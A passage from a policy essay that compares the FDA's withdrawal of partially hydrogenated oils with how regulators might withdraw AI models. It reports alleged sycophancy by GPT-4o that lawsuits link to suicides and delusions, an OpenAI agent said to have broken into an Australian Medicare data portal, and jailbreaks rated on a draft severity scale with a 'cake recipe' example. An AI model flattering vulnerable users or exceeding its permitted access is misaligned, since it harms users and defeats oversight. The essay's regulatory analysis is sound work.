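The cohort studies suggested more harm than the cholesterol changes alone would predict. The FDA inferred that trans fat probably damages the heart in other ways too. *Health effects of trans-fatty acids* (2009), a review for the World Health Organization, offers some support, since it found signs of inflammation and poorer function of the blood vessel lining in both trials and observational studies. Differences between people who eat a lot of trans fat and people who eat little, if the studies didn't fully adjust for them, could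 also explain part of the gap.

### How many deaths the oils caused

In its 2013 notice, the FDA said that removing PHOs would prevent 3,000 to 7,000 deaths from heart disease and 10,000 to 20,000 coronary events a year. These were the best-known figures in the case and the least certain. The FDA credited them to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but they came from a 2012 journal article by two CDC employees, William Dietz and Kelley Scanlon, which carried a disclaimer that it did not necessarily reflect the CDC's position. After the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, asked for a correction, the FDA (2015) admitted the wrong attribution in a letter but said that its safety finding had never relied on the estimate.

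For the final order, the FDA used four methods to make its own estimates of the effect if Americans replaced the trans fat they still ate, about 0.5 per cent of their calories, with other kinds of fat.

| Basis of the estimate | Fall in heart disease | Cases prevented a year | Of which deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDL only | 0.1–0.8% | 1,180–7,510 | 490–3,120 |
| LDL and HDL | 1.0–1.7% | 9,230–15,560 | 3,830–6,460 |
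| Cholesterol ratio with newer blood markers, or disease seen in cohorts | 2.0–6.0% | 18,660–54,900 | 7,740–22,770 |

The highest figure for deaths is about 46 times the lowest, but the FDA could still be confident about the direction of the effect, and its legal question depended on that. A developer or regulator may likewise be able to establish that a model does harm long before anyone can say how many people it has hurt.

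The FDA did not act immediately, even on good evidence. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, petitioned the agency in 2004 to revoke the oils' status. Fred Kummerow, a University of Illinois biochemist who had studied trans fat for decades, filed his own petition in 2009. According to Yates, who interviewed him for the university, Kummerow sued the FDA in 2013 because it had not responded, and the tentative finding came three months later. The lawsuit may or may not have sped up the finding.

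### The allegations against GPT-4o

Researchers had strong evidence that trans fat harmed whole populations, but almost none about any particular victim. For chatbots, the evidence is much stronger for individual cases than for whole populations, because chatbots leave transcripts. Lawyers can show a court exactly what a model wrote to someone who later died.

The fullest example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and which was the standard model in ChatGPT for more than a year. Many users liked its warm manner. The complaint against it is that the warmth shaded into sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and flatter them even when they are wrong or unwell. (An update in April 2025 made this so much worse that OpenAI reversed it within days.)

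Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Seven more suits followed in California in November, four over suicides and three over delusions and breakdowns. The plaintiffs accused OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to market despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic.

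Further suits against OpenAI arrived throughout 2026:

- CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.
- Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, describes a case involving GPT-4o, in which a man with bipolar disorder says that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking.
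- Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three suits in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.
- EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) covers the case of Bowen Wan, who according to the complaint cut her daily dose of medicine from 400 milligrams to zero.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have reached a verdict on whether GPT-4o caused any of these deaths or injuries. EconoTimes notes that the claim about Wan's medicine has not been tested in court. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death. It told the court that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

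As this defence shows, a transcript can establish what the model wrote, and sometimes that the user acted on it soon afterwards, but not what the same person would have done without the chatbot. Lawsuits are also a poor guide to how common a harm is, since they begin with people who were badly hurt and whose families found the conversations and hired a lawyer. They can still be valuable, because a court can make a company hand over internal documents that outside researchers would not otherwise see. But a settlement may end a case before anyone decides what caused the harm.

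### How GPT-4o left ChatGPT

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice and did not give harm as the reason either time. It first removed the model on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 to replace it. It restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, after some of them objected. The Raine family sued OpenAI later that month.

OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT. It announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model on 13 February, together with several other older models. It said customers had asked for GPT-4o back because they needed time to move their work and preferred its conversational style, and that newer models now offered a better personality and more control over tone. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could have been several hundred thousand people.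 OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits or any harm in the announcement, and it kept the model available to other companies through the API.

OpenAI gave commercial reasons for the decision, though safety may have played some part. The company left the model running in other companies' products, which would have been odd if it had concluded that the model was dangerous, unless it thought the danger was specific to ChatGPT.

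Retiring a model for commercial reasons reduces exposure for users at risk as much as a safety withdrawal would, but it produces no finding about whether the model was harmful. Any food maker could read in the FDA's order why PHOs were no longer generally recognized as safe and which related fats were not affected. Other developers could not tell from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o's retirement whether the model had harmed people, let alone which feature was responsible.

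### What studies of chatbot users can show

The closest equivalent to a feeding trial is a randomised experiment by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Two papers describe it, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). The researchers registered their questions in advance. Nearly 1,000 people, each paid $100, used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning addictive or compulsive use.

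People who used the chatbot most tended to report more loneliness and dependence. The researchers did not assign how much people used it, though, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so on this point the experiment was only as strong as a short cohort study. It also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could compare ways of using ChatGPT but could not show whether using it was worse than not using it. With 1,000 volunteers over four weeks, it could provide almost no evidence about outcomes as rare as psychosis or suicide.

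For those outcomes, most of the evidence comes from doctors' accounts and press reports. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. It argues that tests of single answers miss this danger because it builds up over a long exchange. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe feedback loops between chatbots and mental illness, in which the chatbot agrees with a user's unusual belief and the agreement strengthens it. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, provisionally propose a similar mechanism, in which sycophancy and invented facts affect people who were already vulnerable.

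The case literature offers less evidence than it appears to. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists numbered cases, but cases 21 and 22 are an expert commentary and a review of other research, not patients. The entry for case 21 also notes that nobody had systematically measured how much the people concerned used chatbots. Without that measurement, nobody can check whether heavier use does more harm. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a commentary on the field, fairly says that sustained use "may be associated" with loneliness, dependence and problematic use.

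Usage logs could fill part of the gap. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated from its own data that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT has so many users that these are very large numbers of people. But some people in any large population are in crisis in a given week, and the figures do not show which users the chatbot made worse, which it helped and which it did not affect.

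GPT-4o may well help some people with mental disorders. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* cites research showing that over 70 per cent of people with such disorders receive no professional treatment, and earlier reviews that found promising effects from chatbots built for mental health. Most of those chatbots gave prewritten answers, so the reviews provide little evidence about GPT-4o. Still, a fair study of a general chatbot must be able to detect benefit as well as harm. Studies of trans fat had no comparable health benefit to consider.

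Above all, chatbot research lacks an equivalent of LDL cholesterol, which served as a proxy for heart disease in the case against trans fat. Sycophancy is a plausible early sign of harm, and researchers can measure it in an afternoon by giving a model thousands of test conversations. But nobody has shown that a given rise in a model's sycophancy score leads to a given rise in delusions or suicide attempts among its users. Until someone does, a bad score is a reason to investigate and perhaps correct the model, but it cannot substitute for evidence that users were harmed.

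### What reporting laws would catch

Some state laws require AI developers to report serious incidents within a set time. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, generally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours where there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

These deadlines are short, but they apply only to narrowly defined incidents. If someone dies or is injured as a result, California's list of reportable incidents covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or a developer's loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic" risk, but the law sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a model contributed to 60 suicides in different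 homes over a year, they would probably not qualify, because they would not count as a single incident.

Food law's reporting rules also miss slow harm. Since 2009, American food companies have had to notify the FDA within 24 hours if a food is reasonably likely to cause serious illness or death. That works for *Salmonella* in peanut butter, but trans fat acted too slowly to trigger a report. Instead, the FDA repeatedly estimated how much of it people ate, and CDC scientists measured it in blood samples. They found that levels in white American adults fell by an average of 58 per cent between 2000 and 2009.

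For chatbots, the closest equivalent to such monitoring is the reporting required by another California law, SB 243. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots will have to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These yearly counts would show a trend, but a rise could mean either that more users were in trouble or that operators had become better at noticing.

Incident reports suit the misconduct of AI agents much better, because an agent's actions are sudden and leave records. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. In one June case, an agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government did not hear of it until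 September. The harm was quick and traceable, so the delay was in noticing it or in telling the victim. A reporting deadline can shorten either delay.

### Whether a study can finish before the model is gone

GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 21 months. The Nurses' Health Study took eight years to produce its first result on trans fat, and the Framingham study found no harm in men during the first ten years. On similar timelines, a developer would retire any model long before a cohort study could produce results on it.

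The comparison is too pessimistic for some harms. If loneliness and dependence develop within weeks, researchers can measure them within weeks, and the OpenAI and MIT experiment finished while GPT-4o was still in general use. Studies of rare outcomes need more people, not just more time. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. In a group the size of the 1993 nurses' study, researchers would expect only about 21 suicides in 21 months, too few to tell whether heavy users were at greater risk. They would have to follow about 1.8 million people over the same period to expect 431 suicides, the number of heart disease cases in that study.

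ChatGPT has many times that number of users, so such a study is possible in principle. It would have to link conversations held by OpenAI to users' medical records or to death records held by public bodies, with users' consent or under strict legal safeguards. Nutrition researchers had an easier start because they could send out a questionnaire and buy margarine in a shop without the manufacturer's help.

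In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from all users at once, then restored it only for paying customers. A researcher with access to the logs could have compared signs of distress before and after the withdrawal, and between users who regained the model and those who did not. The result would have needed careful interpretation, because paying customers differ from other users and losing a favourite model may itself be upsetting. But the comparison would have taken only weeks, and the data for it may still exist.

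A study can track a trait across several models instead of following a single one. The nurses' study tracked trans fat across products whose recipes changed from year to year. Researchers could track sycophancy similarly by following users through several versions of a chatbot, if the developer recorded which version each person used and kept the old weights for testing. If the developer deletes the logs when it retires a model, nobody can reconstruct them later.

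## The standard of proof: lost agreement on safety or demonstrated harm

How much a regulator has to prove before acting matters a lot if a developer may retire a model before anyone can finish studying its effects. To act against partially hydrogenated oils (PHOs), the FDA had to show only that qualified experts no longer agreed that the oils were safe. It did not need to show that they were unsafe or had made anyone ill.

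### How the test works

The FDA set out the test for whether a use is still generally recognised as safe (GRAS), with the court decisions behind it, in its 2015 order in the Federal Register. It has three steps:

1. Ask whether qualified experts generally agree that there is a reasonable certainty of no harm from that use. They don't have to be unanimous.
2. If those experts are in genuine dispute, the use is not GRAS.
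3. The use then needs the FDA's approval, and whoever wants that approval must prove the use safe.

An ingredient can lose its status as "generally recognized as safe" without experts condemning it, but one dissenting scientist is not enough. The law does not specify how much disagreement is required. In 1980 a federal appeals court held that a "sharp difference" of expert opinion prevented general recognition as a matter of law. Five years later, in a case about Promise toothpaste, a judge held that a court had to consider what the experts had actually said to tell whether a dispute was genuine, so a company's opponents may need more than an expert's signed statement of disagreement.

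The FDA had far more evidence against PHOs than the test required. The order is therefore a weaker guide to cases where there is little data and experts disagree, as is usual with AI models.

### The objections to the order

Opponents of the order mostly argued that the FDA had used too low a standard of proof. Some said the agency had to find a "severe conflict" among experts. The FDA replied that the law required only a lack of consensus, and that any genuine dispute was enough.

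Others argued that small amounts of PHO might be harmless, and that the expert panels had little basis for saying no dose was safe because few trials had tested trans fat below 4 per cent of calories. The FDA answered that, across the trials, LDL cholesterol rose by about 0.04 to 0.05 millimoles per litre for each 1 per cent of calories eaten as trans fat instead of *cis*-monounsaturated fat, with no sign of a safe level. The FDA also made a legal argument that would have held even if the science had been less clear. A safe threshold would not make small uses GRAS unless experts generally agreed that uses below it were safe. The agency had taken the same position in 1986, when it revoked the GRAS status of sulphites on raw fruit and vegetables because it could not set a safe level from the available information.

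One commenter said that the FDA had to show that every PHO was unsafe in every use. The agency replied that it did not have to show that any PHO was unsafe. It said it could treat PHOs as a group because they were the main source of industrial trans fat and there was no consensus among experts that they were safe at any level.

Several commenters objected to the FDA's reliance on expert panels from bodies such as the Institute of Medicine, the American Heart Association and the World Health Organization. They said the panelists were nutrition specialists who had never been asked whether PHOs were GRAS. The FDA replied that evidence linking something in food to a disease is safety evidence, whatever the panel was set up to do. That seems right, because a rule that counted only panels convened to decide GRAS status would let a company ignore most of the published science.

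One commenter argued that labelling was the only lawful way to steer people away from foods that contribute to chronic disease, because Congress had passed a law on nutrition labels in 1990. But that law expressly left the FDA's other powers unchanged. The agency also pointed out that it had used its powers over additives against chronic disease before, for instance when it banned cyclamate sweeteners in 1969 because of concerns about cancer. An AI developer could make a similar argument for warning users instead of withdrawing a model. Whether the argument succeeded would depend on the wording of the law, so anyone drafting a power to withdraw models should specify whether a warning has to come first.

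The objection most relevant to AI concerned reliance. Food companies had built products and factories around the oils, and one commenter said this obliged the FDA to justify its change of position in more detail. The agency replied that it had explained its reasons, and that the GRAS standard did not allow it to consider how far industry had relied on a substance. Reliance could still affect the timing. The FDA gave companies three years to comply, partly so that they could petition for the uses they wanted to keep.

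### The petition for small uses

The Grocery Manufacturers Association filed its petition six days before the FDA published the order. In the petition's summary, it wrote that it still believed partially hydrogenated oils were generally recognized as safe because of their long use in food. But a petition for approval puts the burden of proof on the applicant, and this mattered a great deal when the FDA denied the petition (Federal Register, 2018).

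The GMA first asked for approval in about 60 categories of food. After the FDA found gaps in the petition, the association narrowed the request in 2017 to three uses: carrying flavours and colours, helping in processing, and stopping baked goods from sticking to the pan. Together, these uses would have supplied about 0.05 per cent of the average person's calories as trans fat, a tenth of what Americans had been getting from PHOs in 2012. The GMA argued that the risk was so small that the FDA should ignore it, and gave three reasons.

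The GMA first argued that the risk fell below an acceptable cut-off. It estimated that its uses would cause between 0.42 and 4.54 extra cases of heart disease a year for every 100,000 adults. Using a study of the risks from chemicals at officially accepted doses, plus a safety factor, it derived a range of 2 to 100 per 100,000 that it treated as negligible. Its own highest estimate was above the bottom of that range. The FDA objected that the study covered much milder effects, such as stomach irritation and changes in red blood cells. It then multiplied the GMA's rates by the number of American adults and got 700 to 7,570 cases a year, including 224 to 2,422 deaths.

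The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. If a chatbot with 500 million users seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them each year, it would harm 5,000 people annually, although each user's risk would look trivial.

The GMA's second reason was that nobody could detect any harm at such a low dose. The FDA agreed that feeding trials could not detect it, but said this was because the trials were too small. A trial with about 100 people, roughly the practical limit, can detect a change in LDL only when trans fat supplies around 3 per cent of calories. At 0.05 per cent, a trial would need more than 300,000 people. Newer population studies had found higher risk from differences in intake of 0.3 to 0.6 per cent of calories, but these differences were still roughly ten times the GMA's level. The FDA therefore had to extrapolate. It had good grounds, because the effect had been linear wherever researchers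 could measure it, but neither side had direct evidence at the GMA's level.

In that situation the burden of proof can decide the case. The GMA had to establish a reasonable certainty of no harm and couldn't. If the FDA had been required to demonstrate harm at 0.05 per cent, the GMA would have had a much better chance.

Lastly, the GMA compared its uses with the trans fat that occurs naturally in meat and dairy products, which supplies about 0.46 per cent of calories. The FDA replied that the new trans fat would add to the natural kind and raise people's average trans fat intake by about a tenth.

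The agency never decided whether a negligible risk would have been acceptable, because it found that this one was not negligible. It denied the petition for lack of convincing evidence that the uses were safe.

### A stricter rule: Red No. 3

Unlike the GRAS test, the Delaney Clause in American food law leaves almost no room for scientific judgement. Under the version for colourings, which Congress passed in 1960, a colouring that people swallow is unsafe if it has been found to cause cancer in humans or animals, however small the risk. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that Congress had meant the clause to be "extraordinarily rigid", and rejected the FDA's attempt to exempt a colouring with a negligible cancer risk.

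In January 2025 the FDA used the clause to revoke its approval of Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye found in sweets, cakes and some medicines. Two studies published together in 1987 had found thyroid tumours in male rats that ate large amounts of it. The Federal Register (2025) order explains that the dye appears to cause the tumours by raising a hormone to which rodents are much more sensitive than people. Tests on female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs found no cancer. The highest estimated human intake was 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, while the dose with no thyroid effect in male rats was 35.8 milligrams. (The FDA called this a 210-fold margin, but its own figures give about 143.)

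The agency revoked the dye's approval even though it concluded that the dye met the ordinary standard of a reasonable certainty of no harm. The FDA (2025) said publicly that the scientific evidence did not support claims that the dye put people at risk. It refused to consider alternatives because the law required it to revoke the approval. Food makers have until 15 January 2027 to remove the dye, and drug makers have another year.

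The result looks odd beside the FDA's response to the GMA's petition. The FDA refused small uses of PHO because it estimated that they would kill hundreds or thousands of people a year, but it banned Red No. 3 while estimating that the dye would probably harm nobody. The rigid rule also did not produce quick action. The FDA had accepted the rat findings by 1990, when it ended the dye's use in cosmetics, but it left the food approval in place for another 35 years, until after consumer groups had petitioned.

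A law that made a model illegal as soon as anyone found a jailbreak (a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent) would have the same defect. It would be easy to apply, but it would treat a jailbreak that produces a rude poem the same as one that helps shut down a hospital's computers.

### The argument for using the GRAS test on models

The GRAS test avoids that rigidity, so it is the more promising of the two to copy. The argument for applying it to a deployed model would run like this:

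1. Developers decide for themselves that a model is safe enough to release, much as food makers do with ingredients.
2. Such a private decision should stand only while qualified experts generally agree with it.
3. New evidence has created a genuine dispute among experts about a particular model.
4. The developer must therefore stop supplying the model, or prove that particular uses of it are safe.

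The first premise is broadly true in the United States. Some developers let government researchers test their models before release, but they do so voluntarily. The second premise is attractive because a regulator could act without knowing how many people a model had hurt. That number may be impossible to establish while the model is still in use, as with GPT-4o.

AI models have never had the status that PHOs lost. For decades, most experts who thought about margarine considered it safe. Experts have never reached comparable agreement about a leading AI model, and no law has required it. Food law treats an ingredient that has lost expert agreement the same as one that never had it, because neither is GRAS. A regulator that copied this test exactly would therefore seldom withdraw a model because of new evidence. It would instead find that the model should not have been on sale without approval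 in the first place. The withdrawal rule would become a licensing system, which is a much bigger change, whether or not it is a good idea.

A narrower version could avoid this. A regulator could ask whether experts still accept the specific safety claims that the developer made when it released the model, rather than whether they agree that the model is safe. Anthropic, for example, claimed that safeguards kept the most dangerous hacking abilities of its model Claude Fable 5 out of users' reach, not that the model was harmless. Outsiders can test a claim like that, and experts can agree on it and later change their minds. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. But a developer could protect itself by claiming very little,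 so the law would have to list the subjects that every developer must address.

The third premise needs a body of qualified experts, and no single profession can judge a general-purpose model. Security researchers can assess how much it helps with hacking, but a regulator would need psychiatrists to assess its effect on a depressed teenager. This problem is manageable, since nutrition scientists and cardiologists both contributed to the case against trans fat. Finding independent experts is harder, because many of the people who know most about these models work for the companies that make them or for a competitor, and outside experts often depend on a developer for access to the models.

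AI experts also disagree more widely than nutrition scientists did, and about different kinds of questions. They dispute both evidence, such as whether a safeguard works, and predictions, such as whether future systems will escape human control. If any serious disagreement counted as a genuine dispute, step 3 would be true of every powerful model from the day of its release. The toothpaste case suggests a sensible limit based on the experts' reasons. A regulator could count only disputes that rest on evidence about the model in question.

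### What "intended use" means for a general tool

GRAS status applies to a particular use of a substance, and with food it is usually clear how much oil is used, in which product and for what purpose. The FDA could still reject every use of PHOs together, because trans fat has the same effect on the heart in a biscuit as in a pie.

The harm from a model depends much more on who is using it and why. In a follow-up post about Fable 5, Anthropic sorted requests about computer security into four groups, according to what its safety classifiers should do with them:

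- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, offer far more to attackers than to defenders, and the classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a network, are crimes in some hands and routine work in others. The company blocks these until it has better ways to identify legitimate users.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find, mostly help defenders. The company allows many of these but blocks a large share as a precaution.
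- Benign uses, such as fixing a known flaw, should go through.

A list like this comes close to a statement of intended use, and a regulator could judge the groups separately. If experts came to doubt the safeguards on high-risk work, the developer might have to block that work for everyone but could keep offering the model for tasks like spreadsheets. The objection that the FDA should have judged each use separately is therefore much stronger for models than it was for PHOs.

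Misuse also complicates the standard, because the legal definition of a food additive depends on a substance's intended use, and developers don't intend their models to be jailbroken. If only intended uses counted, a developer could prohibit hacking in its terms of service and then ignore every attack that its model made possible. If foreseeable misuse counted as well, and the standard remained a reasonable certainty of no harm, probably no frontier model (one of the most capable available) would pass. Anthropic says that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that it expects people to find some in its own.

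Every frontier model fails the GRAS test, so the test cannot help a regulator choose which one to withdraw. It also ignores benefits. That mattered little with trans fat, which had no known health benefit and which food makers could replace, but it matters more with an AI model, which may help one person find a tumour and another write a virus.

People who believe that frontier models are too dangerous to sell would accept a standard that no such model can meet. Their view is an argument for banning or licensing the whole category, and legislators should debate that openly instead of settling it through the definition of "safe".

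### Who should have to prove what

Under the GRAS (generally recognized as safe) system, a company initially has to satisfy only itself that an ingredient qualifies. Officials said the FDA's proposed notification rule would not change that, Sherman (2026) reported in October in *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*. To end an ingredient's GRAS status, the FDA must show that experts no longer agree it is safe. The burden of proof then passes to the company.

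The best reason to put a similar burden on AI developers is that they hold most of the evidence. A developer has the model's weights, its internal tests and the records of what users asked. If the government must prove harm, the developer has little reason to share any of this and some reason not to investigate closely. Requiring the developer to prove safety makes gaps in the evidence count against it. The GMA's petition stalled for months because the association had not supplied information the FDA had requested, and the delay did not improve the oils' regulatory status.

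Developers also choose when to release a model and earn money from it, while much of the harm may fall on people who never agreed to the risk. It seems fair for developers to pay to resolve the doubts about safety that they create.

But a burden of proof that is reasonable for a food ingredient may be impossible to meet for a general-purpose model. The GMA had to defend three uses of one kind of oil, and it failed after almost three years. GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for only 21 months. A developer that had to stop supplying a model until it had won a case of that length would abandon the model. Large companies could absorb the loss more easily than small ones. For an open-weight model, there may be no company willing to make the case, even if thousands of people use the model safely.

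Competitors could also abuse a test based on expert disagreement. To get a competitor's model off the market, a company could fund research that raised doubts about the model's safety and wait for experts to disagree, without having to prove that the model was dangerous. This can happen with food too, but food companies, unlike AI companies, seldom have the means to test a competitor's product thousands of times a day until something goes wrong.

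The burden of proof would be more reasonable if it depended on what the regulator wanted to do. To restrict one kind of use, the regulator could be required to show only a genuine, evidence-based dispute about the safeguards, and the developer would then have to prove that they worked. To withdraw the whole model, the regulator should have to show that serious harm had happened or was likely, and that a narrower measure would not prevent it. Under this rule a regulator would sometimes act too late against a model whose harm was slow and hard to measure, as trans fat's was, but it could still restrict uses in the meantime. The alternative would let a regulator withdraw a model over any well-founded doubt about one use, even if millions of people used it for something else.

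### A severity scale for jailbreaks

A rule of this kind needs some way to tell a serious failure from a minor one. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 after the US government, responding to a report of a jailbreak, restricted foreign access to it. When Anthropic restored the model, it complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It has proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes the scale as modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

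The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even an expert |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task does it work on? | A single flaw | Many types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
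| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker learn of it? | Months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted researcher has kept | Already public |

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the level given by the total, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they may not lower it.

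Suppose a model refuses to check other people's programs for security flaws, but a user finds that it will if she calls the program a cake recipe. She tries this on an old program that counts visitors to a website, and the model points out a flaw that any free scanner would have found. The jailbreak adds no capability, so it is CJS-0, no matter how many people know about it.

Suppose the scanners miss the flaw, though a competent professional would find it in an afternoon. The capability gain is then small but no longer zero. The trick works on a few similar programs, so it scores low on breadth. It works first time, but the model only describes the flaw and the user would have to write the attack herself, so it scores in the middle on ease of weaponisation. If she has posted the trick on a public forum, it gets the maximum score for discoverability. Its total would probably fall in the lower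 or middle part of the scale. If she had reported it privately to the developer, the total would be lower, even though the model would behave the same way.

The example shows a weakness in adding the scores together. A public, easy trick that gives attackers very little could score as high as a secret, difficult one that gives them a great deal. Reviewers can raise the second score, but nobody can lower the first. This may do no harm when a developer is deciding which problem to fix first, but it would matter more if a government used the total to decide whether to withdraw a model.

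Capability gain also depends on what else is available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have scored highly, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The FDA rejected a similar argument from the GMA, that its trans fat was trivial beside the natural kind. Anthropic's version is more convincing because an attacker who can get the same answer from another tool gains little from a second source, whereas the GMA's trans fat would have added to what people already ate. But if every developer makes this comparison, each new model makes the next one's abilities look less exceptional, so a jailbreak's score can fall while attackers in general become more dangerous.

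The draft also does not set out what a government should do at each level. Anthropic says it will begin work on a fix immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but it does not say which level would justify restricting or withdrawing a model. A government could set those rules itself, perhaps by requiring a fix at the middle levels and allowing suspension only at the top. It would also need someone other than the developer to check the scores, since the developer has an interest in low ones.

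The draft covers only cybersecurity. It would not help assess the harm alleged against GPT-4o, whose users experienced its warmth and flattery without having to bypass a safeguard.

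## What exactly is withdrawn: the class and its copies

A regulator with enough proof to act still has to specify what its order covers. Producers can get around a definition that is too narrow by changing a detail of the product, while one that is too broad also takes harmless products off the market. After the FDA's tentative finding in 2013, some commenters asked the agency to define partially hydrogenated oils (PHOs) and distinguish them clearly from fully hydrogenated oils.

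### Iodine value as a boundary

The commenters suggested using either the percentage of trans fat in an oil or its iodine value. The FDA chose iodine value, which is the number of grams of iodine that 100 grams of fat absorbs. Iodine attaches to the double bonds in fatty acids, so a highly unsaturated oil absorbs a lot and a fully saturated fat absorbs almost none.

The Federal Register order defines a partially hydrogenated oil (PHO) as a hydrogenated fat or oil that is not completely or nearly completely saturated and has an iodine value above 4. The definition covers both lard and vegetable oil that have been partially hydrogenated. Laboratories can measure the iodine value with any suitable method, such as the international standard ISO 3961.

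The test detects trans fat only indirectly. Untreated soybean oil has an iodine value of about 130 and hardly any trans fat, so a high value means little unless the inspector knows that the fat has been hydrogenated. A *trans* bond is a kind of double bond, so a hydrogenated fat with almost no double bonds left can contain very little trans fat. Fully hydrogenated oils with a value of 4 or less generally contain under 2 per cent trans fat, about the same as ordinary refined oils. If the manufacturer stops the reaction earlier, the trans fat content is typically higher.

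The FDA based the figure of 4 on the fully hydrogenated oils then on the market. The figure therefore reflects what factories could achieve, not a dose at which harm begins. The agency said it aimed to keep industrial trans fat to the minimum feasible with current technology.

### What the FDA left outside

The order excluded fully hydrogenated oils because they contain so little trans fat. It also excluded refined oils in which trans fat is only an impurity. It applied only to human food, not animal feed.

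Natural trans fat was a harder case. Some commenters argued that rejecting PHOs because of their trans fat also cast doubt on meat and dairy products, which contain it naturally. The FDA replied that it could reject an artificial substance without making the same decision about the natural version. It had done so in 1970, when it declared that added glycine, an amino acid that occurs naturally in food, was no longer generally recognised as safe (GRAS). It also cited the Institute of Medicine's view that people could not avoid natural trans fat without major changes to their diets, which might have undesirable effects. These are reasonable grounds for treating the two differently in law, but they do not show that natural trans fat is harmless.

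The FDA also excluded PHOs used as raw material for making other ingredients. The law requires the finished ingredient to be safe, but it does not require the raw material to be GRAS. The agency had no specific information on how much trans fat people ate from this source, and it suggested that companies might need to reconsider their own GRAS conclusions about such ingredients. It did include PHOs used to keep food from sticking to a pan, because it treated that as a use in food.

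Two other exclusions show why a name alone is a poor way to define the class. Partially hydrogenated methyl ester of rosin sounds like a PHO, but it consists of resin acids, which have a different structure from fatty acids. Conjugated linoleic acid is a fatty acid, but its double bonds are arranged differently from those in the fats the FDA counts as trans fat.

### Why one order could cover every PHO

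The evidence linked heart disease to trans fat, which all PHOs contained, so the FDA did not need separate studies of soybean, cottonseed and palm oil. Menhaden oil had GRAS status because it resembled the common PHOs. Once experts no longer agreed that those were safe, the resemblance became a reason to doubt its safety too.

Iodine value made this class workable because laboratories can measure it by a standard method, and because a manufacturer cannot lower a hydrogenated oil's iodine value to 4 without also removing most of the trans fat. A regulator that wants to withdraw a class of AI models needs a similar measurable property, one tied closely enough to the harm that a developer cannot change the property without also changing the harm.

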